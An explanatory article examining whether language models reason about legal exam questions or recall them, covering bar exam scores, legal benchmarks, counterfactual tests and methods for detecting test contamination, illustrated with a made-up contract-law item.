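# Do language models reason about legal problems or recall the answers? Evidence from exam questions and hypothetical cases

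## Legal exam questions and how language models score on them

Law exams have become a standard test of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give a model the multiple-choice questions that future lawyers, law students or judges answer, and count how many it gets right. In 2022 a leading model correctly answered about half the questions on a US practice bar exam. The best models of 2026 score above 85% on a large collection of legal tasks. Researchers mostly accept these scores but disagree about how to interpret them, because a model can choose the right answer by working through the law and the facts or by taking a shortcut, such as recalling the answer.

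### How an exam question works

An item is one test question with its answer options. In the form most familiar from US exams it opens with a fact pattern, a short and usually fictional story of events. Then comes a question about the legal result, and after it four options. One is the key, the option that the examiners mark as correct. The other three are distractors, and a good distractor tempts a candidate who has the law or the facts slightly wrong. Here is a made-up item on contract law:

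> On Monday a gardener posted a letter to his neighbour, offering to sell her his lawnmower for $300. She read it on Tuesday. At nine on Wednesday morning she posted a letter accepting the offer. At noon the gardener, who had found someone willing to pay more, telephoned her and withdrew the offer. Her letter reached him on Friday. She already owned an older mower.
>
> Do the gardener and the neighbour have a contract?
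>
> (A) No, because he withdrew the offer before her letter reached him.
>
> (B) No, because she had paid nothing when he withdrew the offer.
>
> (C) Yes, because her acceptance took effect when she posted it.
>
> (D) Yes, because nobody can withdraw a written offer.

The correct answer is C. American law schools teach students to reach such an answer in four steps, which *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) describes as issue, rule, application and conclusion. The issue here is whether the neighbour accepted before the offer was withdrawn. The question does not state the rule, so the candidate has to supply it. US courts generally treat an acceptance sent by post as effective on posting (the "mailbox rule"), but a withdrawal as effective only once the other side learns of it. She posted her acceptance at nine and he telephoned to withdraw the offer at noon, so they already had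 a contract when he called.

Each wrong answer matches a particular mistake. A candidate who thinks an acceptance counts only on arrival would choose A, and one who overlooks that a promise to pay is enough to bind both sides would choose B. D gives the right outcome for a false reason, since the writer of an ordinary offer can withdraw it until someone accepts. The better price and the older mower are legally irrelevant. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) notes that real bar questions also mix critical details with others that serve only to distract. It reprints an official sample with the same structure, in which a railroad wants to call a resident who did not see the accident but will testify that the train always sounds its whistle. Two options would keep her testimony out and two would let it in, each for a different reason.

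### The tests

Seven tests supply most of the evidence on whether models reason about law.

- The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) is the multiple-choice half of the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states use to license lawyers. It has 200 questions in seven subjects, among them contracts, evidence and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence).
- MMLU professional law is the largest legal part of MMLU, a general test of models in 57 subjects. Its four-option items follow the style of the bar exam.
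- CaseHOLD shows a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case. The model has to pick, from five statements, the holding of that earlier case, meaning the legal point that the court decided.
- LEXam comes from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, drew from them 4,696 multiple-choice items with 4 to 32 options, along with 2,841 questions that call for a written answer.
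- SARA pairs provisions of US federal tax law with a few sentences about a taxpayer, and asks whether a provision applies or how much tax the person owes.
- LegalBench is a collection of 162 short tasks, SARA's among them, which Guha and colleagues assembled from 36 data sources. It covers six kinds of legal reasoning, from spotting the issue to interpreting a clause.
- The Ukrainian judges' exam is a bank of 11,990 four-option items with official keys. The state commission that tests candidates for the appellate courts published it in July 2024, and Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, turned it into a benchmark.

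These tests differ in what they require of a candidate. One sample item that Ovcharov translates has no story and simply asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which looks similar in Ukrainian. Answering correctly depends on knowing article 31 of the Civil Code. LEXam items list several numbered statements and offer combinations such as "i and iii" as options, so an option on its own contains no law.

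### How a model answers, and what guessing earns

Developers train a language model on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The model answers an exam question one token at a time, choosing each token from probabilities it computes from the preceding text. On multiple-choice questions, many recent models write out reasoning before they give the letter of their answer.

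The chance level is the average score from random guessing. It equals one divided by the number of options, which is 25% for four options, 20% for the five in CaseHOLD, and 6.25% for sixteen. A score of 50% is therefore weak on a yes-or-no test but quite strong on a sixteen-option test. If the answer key is uneven, a program can score slightly above chance by always choosing the most common answer. In the Ukrainian bank, for example, always answering A would score 28.9% rather than 25%.

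### From GPT-3.5 to the "90th percentile"

Bommarito and Katz bought a practice Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They ran 107 sample exams with different prompts and settings. With the best prompt, which asked the model to rank its top three choices, GPT-3.5 got 50.3% right. Human candidates got 68%, according to the examiners. The gap varied widely by subject. The model scored 63% in evidence, against 65% for people, and 35% in criminal law and procedure, against 71%.

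The model ranked the correct answer among its top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time, compared with 50% and 75% for guessing. Bommarito and Katz reasoned that a model with no knowledge of a subject would show no such pattern, and that tricky question design might explain part of the poor scores. That is plausible, but a model could also produce this ranking by eliminating options that look wrong, and the ranking alone cannot distinguish this from knowledge of the subject.

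They also had to consider contamination, which is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. They chose this document, which its publisher sells, because they thought the training data was unlikely to include it in a form the model could learn from. They could not check this because OpenAI had not disclosed the data.

Researchers expected a model to pass the multiple-choice section of the bar exam within 18 months, but it took only about three months. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Examination with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports scores on sample questions from the bar examiners of 75.7% for GPT-4, 75.0% for its successor GPT-4o, and 45.1% for GPT-3.5.

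OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's percentile, and the bar examiners publish no official percentiles. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that GPT-4's reported score, 298 out of 400, comes near the 90th percentile only on a chart from a February sitting of the Illinois exam. Many people who sit in February have already failed in July. In February 2021, 426 of the Illinois candidates were repeaters and 284 were taking the exam for the first time. The same score fell below the 69th percentile when compared with a July sitting.

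Martínez then estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time candidates nationwide. The examiners publish a mean of 143.8 for first-timers on the multiple-choice half, and they scale the essays to match, so he took 287.6 as the mean total. He assumed a normal distribution and worked out its spread from the pass mark and the share of first-timers who pass. That put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile. Among only those who passed, the people who go on to become lawyers, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays.

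Martínez replicated GPT-4's scaled multiple-choice score of 158, which is well above the first-timers' mean. The reported essay score of 140 was below that mean, and he doubted how the essays had been graded. His correction therefore concerns the comparison with people and the written half of the exam. His broader objection is that human candidates sit a closed-book exam, whereas a model carries much of its training text in its parameters and in effect takes the exam "open-book". This weakens any claim that GPT-4 was a better lawyer than the candidates it outscored. It doesn't settle whether GPT-4 could apply the law, since a student with the textbook open still has to work out what nine o'clock and noon mean in the lawnmower example.

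### Scores in late 2026

The evaluation company Vals AI maintains a table of LegalBench results, titled *LegalBench*. In the version of 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranks first at 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.97%, and GPT-3.5 scored 64.37%. The top twenty models are within three points of one another. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had already reached 82.21%, so most of the improvement since GPT-3.5 had come by then.

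An average over so many tasks hides the differences between them. Many LegalBench tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Others test only legal knowledge. In one example published by Vals AI, the model must identify where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, and an answer that pointed mainly to Rule 5 counted as wrong, although both rules deal with notice. Some of the remaining 12% may be items like this, where the answer key is debatable, but the average doesn't show how many.

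Ovcharov tested models on 400 items from the Ukrainian exam, which he sampled after filtering out those a smaller model could guess. GPT-5.6 answered 95.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 74.0%. Scores are lower on LEXam's sixteen-option items, where Fan and colleagues report 52.53% for GPT-5.2 and 52.42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about eight times the chance level. Their human comparison is small, covering 30 four-option items in Swiss law, on which a bachelor's student scored 60% and a doctoral-level jurist 80%.

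LEXam also tests how much scores depend on the number of answer options. Fan and colleagues changed only the number of options in 385 items, leaving the questions and numbered statements as they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32. Fewer lucky guesses can explain only part of that drop. If a model solves a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, its score with *n* options is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. The value of *k* should be the same for any number of options, but Gemini's scores give 58% with four options and 34% with 32.

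Scores are probably lower with 32 options because a model then has to judge all five statements in an item correctly. Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations, and every combination is listed. With four options, one or two correct judgements often rule out the other three. The 32-option score is therefore a better measure of whether a model can handle the whole problem, but most legal benchmarks use four options.

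In 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland had OpenAI's o3 write answers to their final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from B to A+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

Models score much lower on whole pieces of legal work than on exam questions. Harvey, a company that makes legal software, has released a benchmark in which models act as agents on such assignments. When Vals AI ran it in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.00%. On another version, which also penalises invented facts, Artificial Analysis reports that Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 15.0%. A task passes only if the work meets every criterion, and there are many chances to miss one in a long document, so these low scores don't prove that the exam scores come from memory.

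The lawnmower item illustrates a narrower doubt about exam scores. If a model answers C, the item or a near copy may have been in its training data. The model may also have ignored the story and chosen C because that option reads most like a correct statement of law. Contract textbooks are full of the mailbox rule, so the model may have produced it because the question mentioned a letter of acceptance, and might do so even if told to assume a different rule. Or it may have compared the time of the posting with the time of the telephone call. All four routes earn the same mark, so a score of nine in ten doesn't show how many answers came from applying the rule to the facts. Finding out would require an experiment that can distinguish between these routes.

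## What counts as reasoning and what counts as recall

Critics who say that a language model has memorised a law exam may mean any of four things.

- Item recall is answering because the model learned this question and its key, or a near copy, in training. It would produce C for the lawnmower item even in a model that knew nothing else about contracts.
- Legal knowledge is what a model has learned about statutes, cases and doctrines in general, such as the mailbox rule. It also helps with questions that nobody has asked before.
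- Option recognition is finding the key from the options alone. Anyone who has read some contract law will doubt that "nobody can withdraw a written offer", and can drop option D without reading about the gardener.
- Preference for a familiar rule is applying the rule that dominates the training text when the question calls for a different one.

These overlap, since a model needs some legal knowledge to recognise a plausible option or to favour a familiar rule, but they matter for different reasons. Item recall doesn't help with next year's exam, and option recognition doesn't help a client, who doesn't arrive with four options. A preference for the familiar rule harms people in states with unusual law, while people elsewhere may never notice it.

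### Why legal knowledge is no fault

Recalling the rule is one of the four steps of legal analysis that law schools teach (issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC). Guha and colleagues give an example in which a federal court has to decide where a company has its "principal place of business". The company sells mostly in Texas, runs a factory in Florida and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. The answer is California, because the Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it. Someone who did not know *Hertz* might well choose Texas because most of the sales are there, and thinking harder about the facts would not correct the mistake.

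Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues argue in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* that performance in law often depends less on inference than on working out which authority applies and is still valid.

LegalBench tests recall and reasoning separately. Guha and colleagues sort its 162 tasks into six types: issue-spotting, rule-recall, rule-application, rule-conclusion, interpretation of legal texts, and rhetorical understanding (for example, recognising when a judge is defining a term). Only five tasks test rule-recall, while nearly three quarters test interpretation, so a model's average score mostly reflects how well it reads clauses.

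In a rule-conclusion task, the prompt supplies the rule. In one example, the model reads that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) governs sales of movable goods and the common law governs contracts for services and real estate, and it must say which of them covers Alice's sale of her bike to Bob. It only has to name the UCC. In rule-application, the tasks are the same, but the model must also explain its answer, and graders check the explanation for errors and for analysis. An explanation that restates the rule and the facts and then names the UCC has no errors, but it earns credit for analysis only if it adds that a bike is a good.

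*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) contrasts tax questions with school mathematics, where a model learns a small set of universal rules in training. Tax rules could have been different, and the model reads them in the prompt. The model therefore doesn't need to recall the rules, but it may still know the real statute and answer from memory.

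A model can also know the law without relying on that knowledge to answer a question. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found that the strongest models could usually pick out a case's holding from its citation alone, but lost little accuracy when he hid the names and citations and left the surrounding passage.

### From a high score to legal reasoning

The argument that a high exam score shows legal reasoning needs five premises:

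1. The item was new to the model.
2. The model needed the question to find the answer.
3. The model applied the rule it was given, and not merely the one it knows best.
4. The answer follows the facts when they change.
5. The exam hypothetical resembles a real legal problem.

An experiment could show that any of these conditions is not met. If a model can fill in the exact words of a hidden wrong option, that is evidence that the question is not new to it, because nobody can work out those words from the law. A fall in accuracy when a researcher rewords the question but keeps its legal content would be another sign. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports such a fall, from 63.5% to 43.7% on average across six models, though on only about 17 law questions.

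A researcher can test whether a model needs the question by deleting it and showing only the answer options. A score clearly above chance shows that the model didn't always need the question, unless the score comes from a habit of choosing one letter. Ovcharov found that GPT-5.6 answered about half of his filtered Ukrainian items correctly without the question.

The premise about the rule fails if, when the facts are equally simple, accuracy depends on how common the stated rule is. Doyle and Tucker, in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, found that models did best with rules that most US states follow, less well with rules that no state follows, and worst with rules that few states follow. An ordinary exam is unlikely to reveal this weakness, because a model that always applies the general American rule will correctly answer any item that asks for it.

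An answer can fail to follow the facts in two ways. A model can miss a fact that decides the case. If the gardener telephones at eight on Wednesday morning, an hour before his neighbour posts her letter, there is no contract, and a model that still finds one has made this mistake. A model can also react to a fact that makes no difference, for example by changing its answer when the mower costs $350. Figures do matter in tax questions. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) changed numbers in both the cases and the statute, and GPT-5's accuracy on yes-or-no items fell from 98% to 73%.

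Exam writers choose complete, consistent facts and make clear which law applies, but clients often do neither. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) points out that a model has to infer which country's institutions a user means before it can reason about that person's taxes. The way users phrase their questions may also steer the answer, an effect that *FramingQA* (2026) measures with tasks from LegalBench. The premise that exam questions resemble clients' problems would fail if models that do well on tidy questions did badly on untidy ones. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), for example, GPT-5 mini computed the right tax for a clean case, then gave the same figure when the description contradicted itself about whether the couple filed jointly.

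If a premise fails, the score no longer supports the conclusion, but this doesn't prove that the model can't reason. A model that has seen a question before may still have worked through it, just as a student who has seen a past paper may. If only the premise about real problems fails, the model did reason about the exam question, but the exam is a poor guide to how it would handle a client's problem.

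### How counterfactual tests work

A perturbation is a controlled change to a question to see whether the answer changes as it should. A counterfactual test changes conditions that people normally take for granted. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a set of background conditions *w*, which they call a "world". For addition, *w* includes the number base.

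In base ten, 45 + 36 is 81. In base nine, it is 82, because a column carries at nine instead of ten. Five and six make eleven, which is one nine and two, so you write 2 and carry 1. Four, three and the carried 1 make eight. The method is the same in both bases, so a model that applies it should do about equally well in either, while a model that has mostly memorized base-ten sums should do worse in base nine.

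A wrong answer could also mean that the model didn't understand the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, a simpler question whose correct answer also differs between the original and changed conditions. For base nine, they ask which number follows a given one. In base nine, 20 follows 18, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base ten.

In a legal version, the "world" is the set of legal rules. A prompt could tell the model to assume that an acceptance takes effect only when it reaches the person who made the offer. Under that rule there is no contract, because the gardener withdrew on Wednesday and the letter arrived on Friday. The comprehension check would be to ask the model when an acceptance takes effect under the assumed rule. If the model replies "on arrival" but still finds a contract, it has understood the rule but failed to apply it.

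Wu and colleagues tried 11 such tasks on GPT-4 and three other models of early 2023. Accuracy was consistently lower on the altered versions, though it mostly stayed above chance. Those models are long out of date, but two of the patterns still help in interpreting newer tests. First, the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer in text, so familiarity seemed to matter more than similarity to base ten. Second, models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

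The hardest part of designing these tests is keeping the altered task as easy as the original. Sums in base nine involve slightly more digits than sums in base ten. A legal rule with a new threshold is probably no harder to apply than the old one, but a rule with an extra exception is. Even rewording can add difficulty. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, lowered the scores of clean models, which had no memory of the test, by about 21 points. A drop in score is therefore evidence of memory only if it is larger than the drop for a clean model, and it is hard to find a clean model to compare with commercial models whose training data is undisclosed.

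A test can also be too easy because the "invented" condition may be familiar. German law, for example, generally treats an acceptance as effective when it arrives, so a model that answers the altered lawnmower item correctly may have learned that rule too. Wu and colleagues add that a model can sometimes convert an altered problem back into the ordinary one and solve that.

### A score for memorisation

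*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the same idea using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out from the characters' statements who is which. After a model solves a puzzle, the researchers change it slightly, keeping the solution method and difficulty the same, and see whether the model solves the new version.

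Accuracy (Acc) is the share of puzzles that the model solves. The consistency ratio (CR) is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. The memorisation score is

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR) = (correct − consistently correct) / total

The two forms agree because the number of correct answers cancels out. Here is the score for three imaginary candidates on 400 four-option law items:

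| Candidate | Correct | Still correct after the change | Acc | CR | LiMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 320 | 304 | 80% | 95% | 0.04 |
| Brittle model | 320 | 240 | 80% | 75% | 0.20 |
| Blind guesser | 100 | 25 | 25% | 25% | 0.19 |

The first two models would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. Their memorisation scores differ fivefold because the brittle model loses 80 of its correct answers, while the steady model loses 16.

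A low memorisation score is not enough to show reasoning, as Xie and colleagues note, because a model that solves nothing scores zero. On multiple-choice exams, a model that guesses has memorised nothing but scores almost as high as the brittle model, because after a lucky guess it usually gets the second try wrong. Luck hardly affects the original measure, since a puzzle with eight characters has 256 possible answers. On four-option items, the score means little unless accuracy is well above chance.

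Xie and colleagues also trained two small models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on these puzzles. Memorisation scores on the eight-character training puzzles rose to about 0.5, but the models also got better at puzzles they had not seen, including ones with more or fewer characters than those in their training set. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-character puzzles before training, and 52% of new ones after training on 10,000 with answers but no worked solutions. Evidence that a model has memorised some exam questions therefore doesn't rule out that it has learned to solve others.

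The trained models' accuracy fell to nearly zero when the puzzle defined knights as the liars. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models still treated knights as truthful, as they usually are in these puzzles. The legal equivalent would be to prefer a familiar rule over the one given.

### Patterns, habits and the routine case

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue that the distinction between reasoning and memorisation is too coarse for newer models. They describe a broader strategy, pattern-based reasoning, in which a model recognises a problem as a variant of a familiar one and applies the familiar solution. On their account, memorisation is the extreme case, in which the model has seen the exact problem before.

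They tested this with puzzles about what people can infer from one another's answers. In the best-known version, some children have muddy foreheads, and each child sees every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks the children whether they know if they are muddy themselves. If there are only two children and one sees that the other's forehead is clean, she knows at once that her own is muddy.

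Gabay and colleagues separately varied the puzzle's story and who sees whom. They used three classic stories and four new ones, such as gymnasts wondering whether they have reached a final. They also replaced the standard arrangement with one in which each person sees only a random selection of the others. Most of the models in their main analysis did well on new stories in the standard arrangement, but all of them did much worse when the arrangement changed.

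The result shows that a model can do much more than recall stored answers and still rely on a familiar structure. It is weaker evidence that the models cannot reason, because the irregular puzzles are also harder. Gabay and colleagues reply that the same step-by-step procedure solves both kinds of puzzle. It does, but the standard puzzles also have a shortcut formula, and a careful human would probably make more mistakes without it.

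To test the objection, suppose a contracts lawyer has advised on a hundred posted acceptances. She reads the lawnmower story and replies that there is a contract, matching the facts to a pattern without consciously going through the four steps. It would be odd to say that she merely remembered the answer, since she had never heard of this gardener, or that she reasoned it out from first principles. The category of pattern-based reasoning fits her well, and it may fit a model that does the same.

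Now suppose the gardener's offer had said, "I must have your reply in my hands by Thursday." Someone who makes an offer can generally decide how and when the other side must accept it, so a letter that arrives on Friday is too late. A good lawyer would notice that sentence and change her usual answer, while a careless one would still tell the neighbour that she owns the lawnmower. We can see this difference in their answers without knowing how they reached them, and a researcher can test a model with the same pair of cases. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the difference inside a model, by estimating which interactions between phrases in a case lie behind a seemingly correct judgment.

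Gabay and colleagues' objection therefore does not affect most of the five premises, because those premises concern how answers respond to changes, not what kind of process produced them. It does make the premise that the item was new a matter of degree, since almost any exam question about a posted acceptance resembles an earlier one. If most items on an exam follow familiar patterns, a model that has learned many of them can score highly without being tested on a case that fits none of the patterns it has learned.

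## Memory of test questions and of the cases they quote

Since the developers of the strongest models keep their training data secret, researchers have to infer from other evidence whether a model is recalling a test question. They can search the web for the question, hide part of it and ask the model to restore the missing words, or ask the model to pick the original from a set of paraphrases. All three methods can produce false positives and false negatives.

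### Searching the web for the question

In their March 2026 audit of MMLU, Reddy M and Karmakar took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all. They entered the first 150 characters of each question into a search engine and collected the text snippets from the top five results. Then they compared the question with the snippets using runs of eight consecutive words, called 8-grams. In the lawnmower item, the first 8-gram is "On Monday a gardener posted a letter to", and the next starts one word later. They flagged a question if the snippets contained more than 30% of its 8-grams and also the exact text of the correct answer.

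This flagged 13.8% of the questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, with six of its nine questions flagged. No law subject was among the fifteen with the highest rates, so at most two of the nine professional law questions met both conditions.

The method probably misses more in law than in philosophy. A snippet shows only a few lines of a page, so a long fact pattern is unlikely to reach 30% even if the page contains all of it, and the snippet may end before the answer.

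Finding a question online doesn't show that a model remembers it, either. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, was able to check this for the Olmo models because their developers publish the training data. He searched OLMo 2's data for a 15-word passage from the middle of each problem in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found the passage for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. He then gave the newer Olmo 3 the first 60% of each problem and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. It came close on 1 of the 28 problems whose passage he had found in general web text, and on 16 of the 163 whose passage he had found nowhere. The comparison is rough, since Olmo 3's developers had removed known test questions from part of its training data, but in this test, finding a problem in web text did not help predict whether the model could recite it.

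### Restoring a hidden option or word

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested six models directly for recall, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. In one test, they hid a wrong option and asked the model to reproduce its original text, after showing it the rest of the item and telling it which option was correct. In another, they blanked out the longest content word in the question and asked the model to restore it. They counted an item as memorised if the model gave the exact hidden word or matched at least half the words of the hidden option.

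On average, 72.5% of the items met this standard, but ordinary skill with language could explain many of these successes. In the lawnmower item, the missing word is "telephoned", the longest in the item. A reader who sees that at noon the gardener "____ her and withdrew the offer" has a fair chance of guessing it. Reddy M and Karmakar compare their results with the roughly 0.002% chance of drawing the right word at random from a whole vocabulary. That baseline is far too low, because the rest of the sentence narrows the choice.

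Someone who has never seen an item before can also easily match half of a hidden option. Suppose a researcher hides option A of the lawnmower item, "No, because he withdrew the offer before her letter reached him." Someone who sees the other three options and knows that C is correct might write, "No, because he withdrew the offer before he received her letter," which reproduces nine of the eleven words.

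The whole option is much harder to guess word for word. Five of the six models reproduced it exactly in 13% to 21% of the items. A few of these may be deducible too, for instance where the options are "true, true", "true, false" and so on, but a model that reproduces an examiner's full sentence has probably seen it before. The audit gives no separate figure for law.

DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. It never restored an option or a word exactly, yet it matched at least half the words in 76.6% of the hidden options, more than any other model. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had stored MMLU's content but not its wording. A technical fault seems at least as likely. DeepSeek-R1 writes long reasoning before it answers, and a program that compared all of that text with the hidden option would find many shared words but no exact match. The model also got only 29.2% of the audit's unaltered questions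 right, close to blind guessing, although Kordjamshidi and colleagues cite results in which it answers about 92% of SARA's yes-or-no tax questions correctly.

Anand measured how often a test of this kind raises a false alarm. He gave seven models the beginnings of mathematics problems and counted a problem as memorised if a model's continuation closely matched the real ending. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did this for 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words left to restore, but for only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Short endings are often predictable. He also gave the models the first 80% of each problem from a 2026 competition, which none of them could have seen, and they still restored 6.2% of the endings exactly. Many of these problems end with a stock request such as "Find m+n".

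Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words for the model to restore and running the same test on new questions in the same style. Reddy M and Karmakar blanked out only a single word and had no new questions for comparison.

The test can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, restored 54.6% of the MATH-500 endings exactly. DeepSeek trained that model further, and when Anand gave the resulting model the same task, it restored 2.6%. The new model may still benefit from its predecessor's training on those problems without being able to reproduce them, but Anand's experiment can't confirm this. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the questions.

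### Did rewriting the law questions make them harder?

The audit's best-known result for law comes from a test in which GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in six subjects, replacing key names with descriptions. A question that mentioned *Hertz*, for example, might refer instead to the Supreme Court's decision about where a car-rental company has its headquarters. Accuracy in law fell from 0.635 to 0.437, while accuracy in history fell only from 0.823 to 0.802. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign that models rely on the familiar wording of law questions.

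There were probably 16 law questions, since six models would then have given 96 answers, and the two scores match 61 and 42 correct out of 96. Together the models lost 19 correct answers, or about three each. If the rewriting had spoiled three questions that every model previously answered correctly, that would account for 18 of the 19.

Rewording a law question can easily remove a fact that its answer depends on. In the lawnmower item, the answer depends on the neighbour having posted her acceptance. A rewriter who changes "posted" to "sent" removes the fact that triggers the mailbox rule, and one who writes that the gardener "changed his mind later that day" removes the withdrawal. Reddy M and Karmakar instructed GPT-4o to keep the correct answer the same, but they do not report having a lawyer check that it did.

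Rewriting a question can also make it harder without changing the answer. A candidate who reads a description of *Hertz* has to identify the case before applying it, and a human lawyer would sometimes fail at that too. In the HellaSwag experiment described earlier, plain paraphrasing lowered the scores of models with no memory of the test by about 21 points, slightly more than the drop in law here. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model whose overall accuracy did not fall on them, perhaps because it found its own phrasing easier.

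Two further details weaken the result. Reddy M and Karmakar say that accuracy fell most in the subjects most exposed on the web, but professional subjects, the group that includes law, had a flagging rate of 12.7%, slightly below the average for the whole test, and accuracy in mathematics, which belongs to the most exposed group, fell by only five points. Average accuracy on the original questions is also 66.0% in their breakdown by subject but 61.5% in their breakdown by model, although both should summarise the same answers. The starting score for law may therefore be too high.

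Rewording alone does little to lower models' accuracy on tax law cases. Kordjamshidi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 172 SARA cases that need no arithmetic, keeping the meaning and the figures. Eleven of the twelve models they tested scored within three points of their original accuracy, and one improved by six. A model that relied on the exact wording of these cases should have done worse. The MMLU audit is a reason to repeat the experiment with several hundred law questions and a lawyer to check them, but it can't show how much of a law score comes from memory.

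### Picking the original from paraphrases

A model may recognise a text that it can't recite. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) describes a test for this. Another model makes several copies of a test item and replaces a few words in each with synonyms. The model under test is given the original, three altered copies and the option "none of the above", and has to pick the one that appears word for word in the dataset. It answers with only a letter, so the quiz also avoids the filters that stop some models from reciting copyrighted text.

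Models tend to favour some answer positions over others. Golchin and Surdeanu measure this bias with a preliminary quiz in which all four texts are altered, so that E, "none of the above", is always correct. On 100 news items, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, E 71 times, and B, C and D never. If they had then put the original texts at A, some of its correct choices would have come from its bias towards A. They instead put the originals at B, C and D in turn, and GPT-4 chose them 88, 80 and 75 times respectively. They report the highest of these scores.

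They then correct for the correct choices that the model would have made out of habit:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of items in which the model chose the original, and "expected" is the share in which it chose the same letter when the original was absent. The denominator is the most a model could gain over its habit of choosing that letter, so κ (kappa) is the share of that gain it achieved. In the news example the expected share is zero, so κ equals the observed share, 0.88.

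The correction matters if, for example, a model picks the original in 29 of 100 items after picking the same letter 6 times in the preliminary quiz. Then κ = (0.29 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) = 0.23 / 0.94, or about 0.245. Golchin and Surdeanu would report a range from 24.5% (corrected) to 29% (raw).

To check the method, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on items from two datasets too new for the models to have seen before. The models' raw scores ranged from 70% to 87% when this training included all the quiz items, and from 2% to 5% when it included none. For these two models, at least, the quiz rarely counted unseen items as seen.

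### The quiz on SARA

Kordjamshidi and colleagues gave this quiz to 13 models or model settings, using items from the SARA tax dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the altered copies. It could swap "other" for "additional", or "equal" for "equivalent", but it had to keep names, dates, figures and legal terms unchanged and avoid any word that would look out of place in a tax statute. The result was 24.5% to 29% for GPT-4o, the range in the worked example, and 90.5% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro.

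The table shows quiz results and SARA accuracy for the nine models with both figures. The models answered the tax questions directly, with the statute in the prompt.

| Model | Picked the original (corrected to raw) | Yes-or-no questions correct | Tax computed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92% | 94.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8–82% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1–73% | 89.7% | 72.9% |
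| o4-mini | 56.6–64% | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61% | 93.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57% | 93.8% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9–44% | 89.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37% | 85.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29% | 83.5% | 10.4% |

Models that recognised more items generally answered more of them correctly. The correlation between the raw quiz score and accuracy is about 0.74 for the yes-or-no questions and 0.82 for the computed tax. One exception is GPT-5.1, which recognised fewer items than GPT-5.2 but was more accurate on both kinds of question. Gemini 3 Pro's raw quiz score is 63 points above GPT-4o's, but its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions is only 11 points higher.

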